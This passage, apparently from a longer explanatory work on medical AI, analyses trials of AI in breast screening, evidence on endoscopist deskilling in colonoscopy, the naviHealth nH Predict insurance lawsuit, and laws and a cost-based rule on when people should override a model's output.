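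The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would have caused symptoms before the woman's next scan. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, which makes sensitivity 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

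Most of the 76 extra cancers would apparently have stayed hidden until at least the next screening without AI support. If all of them would have surfaced between screenings, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, and even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33. Finding the hidden cancers one round earlier could be very valuable, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting those is overdiagnosis, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery. The trial has not shown whether AI support reduces deaths.

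### The German study

In MASAI, the AI could reduce the number of people reading a scan from two to one. In PRAIM, the German study, two people still read every scan, and the AI was meant to influence what they noticed.

The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone had read them. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% of scans as a "safety net", but did not flag them at first. If the radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider and accept or reject the alert.

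The designs divide the decisions differently:

| Decision | Standard double reading | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many radiologists read the scan | Always two | One or two, depending on the AI's score | Always two |
| What the AI shows the reader | Nothing | Marks on suspicious areas | A "normal" tag before reading, or an alert after a dismissal |
| Whether to recall the woman | Radiologists | Radiologists | Radiologists |

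Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gave the AI a more independent role. A high enough AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while they read, so the AI could not influence them.

PRAIM included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls.

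Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, so those women weren't assigned to the AI group at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing, and some read the scans with that tag in the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. One practical reason was that enlarging all four images of a woman's breasts at once helps with difficult cases, and for part of the study the AI software couldn't do this.

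The control group therefore had more than its share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis when they learned of this. They gave most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
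|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and changed a 16% increase in recalls to a 2.5% decrease. The higher detection rate is believable because the known bias had put more of the cancers in the control group, and because MASAI also found a gain with random assignment. The claim that AI support did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Other statistical methods gave similar results, but none of them can correct for unrecorded reasons for using the AI software. For example, a radiologist might have opened a scan in it because they felt unsure about the scan. Vara also employed some of the study's authors.

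More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, where about 70% of the extra cancers were invasive.

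### When the radiologist and the AI disagreed

PRAIM's records show what happened in the AI group when a radiologist's judgement differed from the AI's:

| Disagreement | Scans | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tagged the scan normal, but it went to a consensus conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| The radiologist dismissed the scan, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
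| The radiologist dismissed the scan and rejected the alert | 1,156 | Not reported | Not reported |

Radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found when they overrode the "normal" tag, but fewer than three when they changed their minds after an alert. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after alerts would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

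The third row matters as much as the other two. Some of the rejected alerts were surely false, and rejecting them spared women a needless recall. Others may have been cancers that the radiologist dismissed for a second time. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of these women later developed cancer.

Radiologists saw the "normal" tag before they reached a judgement and the alert only afterwards. Judging first seemed to make some of the physicians in Xu's study less deferential to the AI. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the "normal" tag may reduce recalls through automation bias, which could also cause missed cancers when a tag is wrong.

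They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers in the first row, or about one for every 7,700 scans with the tag. A health system might accept that in exchange for sparing 1,905 women a recall, but it would be a much bigger change than the one tested in MASAI, where one radiologist, instead of two, read each scan with a low score.

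### Why screening suits the AI, and where it doesn't

AI has a better record in breast screening than in chest X-rays, where CheXpert did little for radiologists, and several features of breast screening may help explain the difference. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has to decide only whether the woman needs more tests for breast cancer, whereas a chest X-ray can raise a dozen questions. The United Kingdom alone carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, and such large numbers let researchers measure small differences in rare outcomes. A biopsy confirms most cancers within months, and later diagnoses reveal many of those that screening missed.

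Radiologists in a screening programme also have little local knowledge to add. The women have no symptoms to report, and the most useful evidence beyond the current images is usually the previous set, which Vara's software also compared. Broken-leg cases are therefore rarer than on a hospital ward. MASAI's rule was a simple cut-off that anyone could check, unlike deferral rules that a program learns from data.

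Occasionally a woman knows something that the images don't show. Suppose she tells the radiographer that she found a lump last week, and her scan scores 2. The low score is no reason to reassure her, because it describes only the images, and some cancers are invisible on a mammogram. She needs a different kind of appointment, and a clinic that relied on the score alone would be ignoring the only local knowledge it had.

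The AI's scores can also shift when it is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services in the UK. The system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but had slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset its threshold because these scans differed too much from the earlier ones.

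In a system like MASAI's, it would be a serious problem if a new scanner made the AI give every image a slightly lower score. Fewer women would score 10, so more scans would have only a single reader. Staff might welcome the lighter workload, and the missed cancers might not appear for two years. A programme can guard against this by tracking how many scans get each score every week.

MASAI also tested only one version of one program, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The trial took place in a country where two radiologists already read each scan, so a country that uses a single reader would have no second reading to save.

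A larger trial, announced in November 2026 in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, is under way in the UK. It tests whether most scans need only one specialist, and will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. A specialist will still see every scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* supports the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

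### Colonoscopy without the AI

In all of these designs, a person can still catch the AI's mistakes. That protection weakens if people lose the ability to find cancers by themselves. The best-known evidence of this risk comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent the disease. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can help by drawing a box around a possible growth on the live video.

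*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give staff time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

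| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. If the AI caused the fall, using it only partly made up for the loss, because endoscopists using AI still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. The difference between those last two rates could be due to chance.

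Calling this skill loss may be too strong even if the AI was responsible. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who grow used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. A habit of waiting for the AI to mark a polyp could carry over to procedures without AI. That habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would harm patients in the same way.

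The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the AI to 1,382 after. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen both with and without the AI, as the table shows it did. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

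Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. A few people with unusually high rates that autumn could account for much of the result. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

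### Later studies

The best attempt to repeat the finding took place in Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The 5,013 colonoscopies took place between 2021 and 2025, and the outcome was the share in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

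| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group did better with the AI. Neither group had changed significantly by the third phase, so the study found no lasting harm or learning.

This result contradicts the Polish one less directly than it seems to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist during use and fade afterwards. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, losing it would have had little effect on them. Harm also remains possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as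 large as the one in Poland.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in endoscopists' performance in colonoscopies done without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an accompanying editorial, reports that endoscopists with high initial detection rates improved. But the study covered a single centre, some of its researchers had developed the AI, and endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

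*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. It notes that endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That could explain the difference in adenomas, but an invasive cancer is usually large enough to be hard to overlook. The size of the gap may mean that the two groups of patients differed in ways that the researchers' matching did not account for.

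AI may also help people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six people. Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is less likely than the Polish figures alone would indicate, but none of them gives a good estimate of how doctors who use AI on some days perform on the days without it.

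### A check that depends on a skill

Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, a radiologist working alone misses 20, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 2. If her skill declines until she misses 40 alone, together they miss 4. Their joint detection rate falls from 98% to 96%, which a hospital could easily overlook, even though she is now twice as likely to miss a cancer that the AI has missed.

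The loss becomes obvious only when the AI fails, which is when the hospital most needs the radiologist's check. If a new scanner makes the AI miss 40 cancers instead of 10, the pair would miss 8 with her old skill and 16 with her reduced skill. The AI and the radiologist tend to miss some of the same faint cancers, so all of these totals would be higher.

No one has measured whether MASAI's radiologists lost any skill. A system like theirs could weaken radiologists' skill because they get used to the marks on the images and do fewer readings. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose some of their spatial memory in a similar way. If programmes respond to the lighter workload by employing fewer radiologists, each one will get as much practice as before, but fewer people will be able to take over when the AI breaks down.

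Skill loss would also distort trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that endoscopists in colonoscopy trials often work with AI on some days and without it on others. If using AI makes them less careful without it, the comparison group does worse than ordinary care, and the trial overstates the AI's benefit. In Poland, comparing results with and without AI only in the period after its introduction would suggest a gain of 2.9 points, although the detection rate was higher before AI was introduced. The same could apply to mammography trials in which the same radiologists read scans with and without AI.

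van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that some change in skills is harmless, because doctors can spend the attention they save on other parts of the job. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. In a reply, the Polish researchers describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and call for trials that could test whether the effect is real.

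Measuring doctors' unaided skill separately is difficult. The Polish study needed 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies to detect a fall of 6 percentage points, and it could not reliably identify which individuals had got worse. Doctors who practise on real patients without AI may also miss adenomas. At the Polish centres, they found adenomas in about three fewer patients in every 100 on days when the AI was off. Simulated cases avoid this risk, and if they come from past patients whose outcomes are known, a hospital can include as many hidden cancers as it needs to test each doctor.

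## Insurance predictions, and laws on who has the final say

Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial could recall a woman for tests whatever score the AI gave her. Case managers at naviHealth, which manages care for American health insurers, describe having much less freedom. The company uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient will need in a nursing home, and former staff say they risked losing their jobs if their patients stayed much longer than it predicted.

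The evidence comes from journalists, official inquiries and a lawsuit against naviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth Group. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

### How nH Predict sets a date

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, a private insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. This includes daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility after a serious illness, typically for up to 100 days. Because the insurer's income is fixed, every extra day in the facility costs it money.

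*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of the authors' articles for the health news site STAT, describes how the program works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The program finds similar people among 6 million past patients and predicts a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted a 17-day stay.

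Several former employees found the prediction useful for planning, but it is an average, and some of the patients it is based on took much longer to recover. The program also risks target bias, because it predicts how long patients stay, not how long they need to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care-management score, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The program would then predict an early discharge for similar patients. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy.

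Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted end of her stay, although staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. An outside reviewer sided with the insurer, but a judge later ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. The timing suggests that the prediction influenced the denial, but the judge ruled on her need for care, not on the algorithm's role.

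### The staff targets

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 naviHealth gave a case manager a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days to meet the 2023 target.

Because the target applied to the total, one patient could stay longer if others left early. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond a predicted stay of 13.2 days. If one of the ten patients stayed 16 days longer than predicted, the other nine would have to leave a combined 15 days early for the case manager to meet her target.

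The target would be hard to meet even if the predictions were right on average. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 459 days in all, and can exceed that total by less than five days. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by five days (an invented figure), the total will typically be off by about 26 days. She would go over the limit about 43% of the time by chance alone.

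naviHealth told STAT that the target used company-wide data, in which such luck would largely cancel out. It also said that the target was one of several measures of performance, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. But the 1% figure appeared in an individual case manager's goals. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so the target may not have been the only reason. Most of the other former employees spoke anonymously.

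UnitedHealth says the claim that it pushes staff to deny care with the tool is false. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve care but not deny it. It also says that a physician reviews every case that could end in a denial, and that nH Predict is only a "care support tool". As written, this policy protects patients from a nurse or therapist who wants to end their coverage. But it lets case managers overrule the tool only to approve more care, and the target discouraged them from doing so.

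UnitedHealth had some reason to monitor how often staff deviated from the prediction. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and people who are free to override a formula tend to make too many exceptions. But a target for total days doesn't distinguish justified extensions from wasteful ones. Reviewing a sample of extensions would have shown which were justified.

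The case managers' accounts describe pressure from an employer rather than automation bias. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions because they trusted the aid or were too busy to check it, whereas Lynch had met her patients and thought some of the dates were wrong. When an employer penalises departures from an algorithm's output, staff may follow it even if none of them believes it. The California nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert she knew was wrong was in much the same position.

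Training about automation bias or a clearer explanation of the prediction would do little for someone who already disbelieves it, so the penalty has to change. Penalties also make the program harder to evaluate. If staff send people home on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not those people have recovered.

### Most patients never appeal

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that patients who appeal UnitedHealth's denials win more than 90% of the time. They base their claim of a "90% error rate" on these reversals, and social media posts have repeated the figure. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That would be about two appeals for every 1,000 denials, so the reversals are almost no evidence of whether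 the other 998 denials were wrong.

Better figures come from the inspector general of the US health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. For 1,000 denials, that means:

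| | Denials | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 180 | 171 |
| Not appealed | 820 | Unknown |

If every overturned denial was a mistake, at least 17% of all denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99%, because nobody knows how many of the 820 unappealed denials were mistakes. People may appeal mostly when they have a strong case, so the unappealed denials could be more likely to be correct. But some of the sickest patients have no one to appeal for them. An overturned denial also isn't always a mistake, since a doctor may have sent in missing records. Independent doctors could settle much of this by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

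naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of its denials. However, these figures concern admission to a facility, not the date when payment stops. One employee told STAT that naviHealth had stopped using nH Predict to screen admissions in the summer of 2023. The figures therefore cast doubt on naviHealth's decisions in general but say little about the program.

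Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says the inspector general ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Such variation may justify some denials, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the denials that patients challenged.

Winning an appeal may also bring only a few more days of care. A former case manager told STAT that a supervisor instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won, and that another denial almost always followed. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis. naviHealth says a repeated denial can be justified, for example because the patient's home now has a ramp.

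### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plan members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed two of their seven claims to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith. He dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Those two claims survived because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' version of the facts is true, so the ruling does not establish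 that anyone was denied care because of nH Predict or that the 90% figure is correct.

The main claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| naviHealth set a target of less than 1% | Internal documents reported by STAT; the company disputes how it used the target |
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors | Plaintiffs' allegation, which the company denies |
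| Over 90% of appealed denials are reversed | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| UnitedHealthcare's denials of care after hospital rose sharply | Company data in a Senate staff report |

The last row comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The report calls the increase troubling whether software or people caused it, so it doesn't establish that nH Predict was responsible.

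In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but the company does not have to disclose the source code. The court's *Order* (2026) leaves open whether naviHealth used the program to decide coverage. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A federal judge in Kentucky has allowed similar contract claims against Humana, another large insurer, to proceed, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025).

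A trial might not resolve the problem that the case managers described. UnitedHealth promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide, and it says a physician signs every denial. If a signature is enough to keep that promise, the company could win even if the physicians routinely deferred to the program. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that a decision made under pressure to match a prediction isn't a clinical decision.

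### What the rules require

Medicare's own rule avoids part of this difficulty because it covers the reasons for a decision as well as who makes it. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. Medicare's regulators told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. A judge applied the same principle in 1987, before the software existed, ruling in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy.

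California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides. Only a physician or another qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. An insurer's software also may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups. But the law may not protect people with Medicare Advantage plans, since federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for those plans.

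A federal anti-discrimination rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, health organisations that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. nH Predict uses age, so the rule probably covers it if it guides care. The care-management score that predicted cost did not use race, so an organisation looking for tools with such inputs could have missed it, although the rule also bans discrimination in general. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's protections for gender identity, but the duties on decision tools otherwise remained in force. Those duties do not give staff a right to override a tool's output.

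The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some software that advises health professionals as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA treats urgency as a reason to doubt that they can do this, because they may not have time. Under the revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Ross and Herman report that the FDA doesn't evaluate the tools insurers use to decide what to pay for, so these rules don't apply to nH Predict.

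The European Union has the most explicit rule on overrides. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

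These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. For AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not expressly forbid a target like naviHealth's. A regulator could argue that employees who may lose their jobs for overriding an output lack the authority that Article 26 requires, but nobody has been able to test that argument.

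### Time, information and penalties

A right to override is useful only if people notice when an output is wrong and are able to act on it. Skitka's experiments with students and the experiments with pilots suggest that a formal duty to check does little by itself to help people notice errors.

Checking takes time that many reviewers lack. One naviHealth case manager, who had 27 patients, and 40 during one recent week, told STAT that nobody could process that many properly. When staff complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. naviHealth says it trains its physicians to read all the records. In a separate lawsuit described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working that fast might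 satisfy a rule that only doctors may deny care, but could hardly have considered each patient's circumstances.

Fast decisions aren't always careless. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the Senate report, the minutes of an internal meeting attributed the extra denials to evidence the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, or the reviewers may simply have followed the model. Doctors who hadn't seen the model's output would have to review the same cases to find out.

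People also need to know what an output is based on. Christine Huberty, a lawyer for Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often saw the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. In a training document, naviHealth told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth says it wanted to draw out evidence, and the question is fair. The nurse may know that the patient lives alone at the top of a flight of stairs. But she can't tell whether the prediction already accounts for that without knowing who the similar patients were, and naviHealth declined to give details of its database.

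There is little direct evidence about what happens when an employer removes the pressure. In November 2023, naviHealth lifted rules that had stopped frontline staff from approving skilled care for most permanent nursing home residents. One employee said that managers had restricted them and were suddenly giving them freedom. Seven months later, the insurers in the inspector general's study and their contractors still denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. But those figures cover many companies, and there is no earlier rate to compare them with, so they can't show whether naviHealth's change helped.

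naviHealth's own records would be a better test. They could show whether case managers asked for fewer extensions as the target tightened, and whether more patients then returned to hospital. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of its care coordinators since November 2017, so the lawsuit may provide part of the answer.

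## When the output should prevail over the person

A case manager with the right to override nH Predict would still have had to decide which of its discharge dates to reject. Some of her patients could safely go home on the predicted day, and some of her doubts were probably mistaken. Whether she should override a date depends on whether she knows something relevant that the model doesn't, how accurate the model is for similar cases in the same place, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and whether she can tell when to depart from the model.

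The cases so far give very different answers:

| Case | What people knew that the model didn't | Model's accuracy there | What errors cost | Could the person tell when to depart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow Creek bridge | The bridge had gone | Wrong | A death, or a short detour | Neighbours could, the driver couldn't |
| A9 closure | What the lane could carry | Wrong | Delay either way | Not from the junction |
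| Delivery routes | Opening hours, gates, parking | Good on the order of stops | Minutes, failed deliveries | Sometimes |
| First Epic sepsis model | Bedside signs, other illnesses | Poor at Michigan | Late treatment, or a needless check | Often |
| Care-management score | Why a patient missed visits | Good on cost, poor on illness | A sick patient gets no nurse | Rarely |
| Chest X-rays | The patient's history | Above most radiologists, by one panel | A missed finding, or a false alarm | Not reliably |
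| Language-model advice | Little, in written cases | Wrong in half of cases, by design | A wrong diagnosis | Often not |
| Breast screening | Very little | Good in the Swedish trial | A missed cancer, or a needless recall | Not yet known |
| nH Predict | The patient's recovery and home | No published study | An unsafe discharge, or extra days | Perhaps, at a risk to their jobs |

Knowing something extra is not enough to justify overriding the output. Doctors in the care-management programme presumably knew a good deal about their patients, but they corrected little of the score's racial gap.

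The best case for following the output is in breast screening, where radiologists have little local knowledge to add, and letting the output decide how many radiologists read a scan. The care-management score is one of the worst cases because it accurately predicted the wrong thing.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, as far as the person can judge. C_a is the loss from following a wrong output, and C_h is the loss from overriding a right one. Following the output costs p × C_a on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p) × C_h. Overriding is therefore better when

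p > C_h / (C_a + C_h)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose an app reports that the main road is closed and offers a detour that takes ten minutes longer. If the closure is false, a driver who follows the app wastes 10 minutes. If it is real, a driver who ignores the app has to queue and turn back, and loses perhaps 30. She should therefore ignore the app only if the probability that the closure is false exceeds 30 / (10 + 30), or 75%. If she merely suspects a mistake, she should take the detour.

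That calculation leaves out the people who live along the detour. If each extra car harms them and the other drivers by the equivalent of another 20 minutes, C_a rises to 30 and the threshold falls to 50%.

If an app sends a driver over a bridge that may be missing, avoiding the bridge might take her ten minutes longer. If the bridge is gone and she drives off the edge with 40 years left to live, she loses about 21 million minutes. Most drivers would see the gap and stop. If only one in 100 would go over, the average loss when the bridge is gone is about 210,000 minutes, so the detour is worth taking if the chance that it is gone is above roughly 1 in 21,000. Counting a life in minutes is crude, and the detour has its own small risk of a crash, but a single warning from a neighbour should be enough to make her turn round.

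The rule would not have saved Philip Paxson, because he had no known reason to doubt the route. Google had a resident's report, so it was better placed to apply the rule.

An output can also be worth following even when it is probably wrong. At Michigan, 88% of the first Epic model's alerts were false. Checking the patient was worthwhile if ignoring a real case was more than about seven times as bad as making a needless check.

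The rule assumes that overriding a wrong output leads to the right answer, which is true only when there are two options. A doctor who correctly rejects a model's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The rule also leaves out the option of checking. A driver who can call the county to find out whether the bridge is standing doesn't have to guess. The biggest weakness is p, because people are often poor judges of when a model is wrong.

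### Overriding only for a named fact

Suppose a person and a model each judge 1,000 cases with two possible answers, and every mistake costs the same (the figures are invented):

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 |

Following the model every time gets 850 cases right, and following the person gets 800. The model and the person disagree in 250 cases, and the person is right in 100 of those.

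Now suppose she overrides the model only when she can name a relevant fact it lacked. This happens in 60 of the disagreements, and she is right in 45. She gains 45 cases and loses 15, so the total rises from 850 to 880. Picking the right side of every disagreement would bring the total to 950.

The gain comes entirely from choosing the right cases. If she overrode 60 disagreements at random, she would be right in about 24 of them, and the total would fall to 838. If she relaxed her standard and named a fact in 120 disagreements, and 55 of those overrides were correct, the total would fall to 840.

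The fact therefore has to be one that somebody could check and that the model did not already use. A broken leg qualifies, but a patient's frailty may not, because the score may already reflect it.

The result also depends on how much harm a wrong override does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is three times as large, her 45 successes and 15 failures cancel out. The cost rule gives the same answer, because the threshold is then 75% and she is right 75% of the time.

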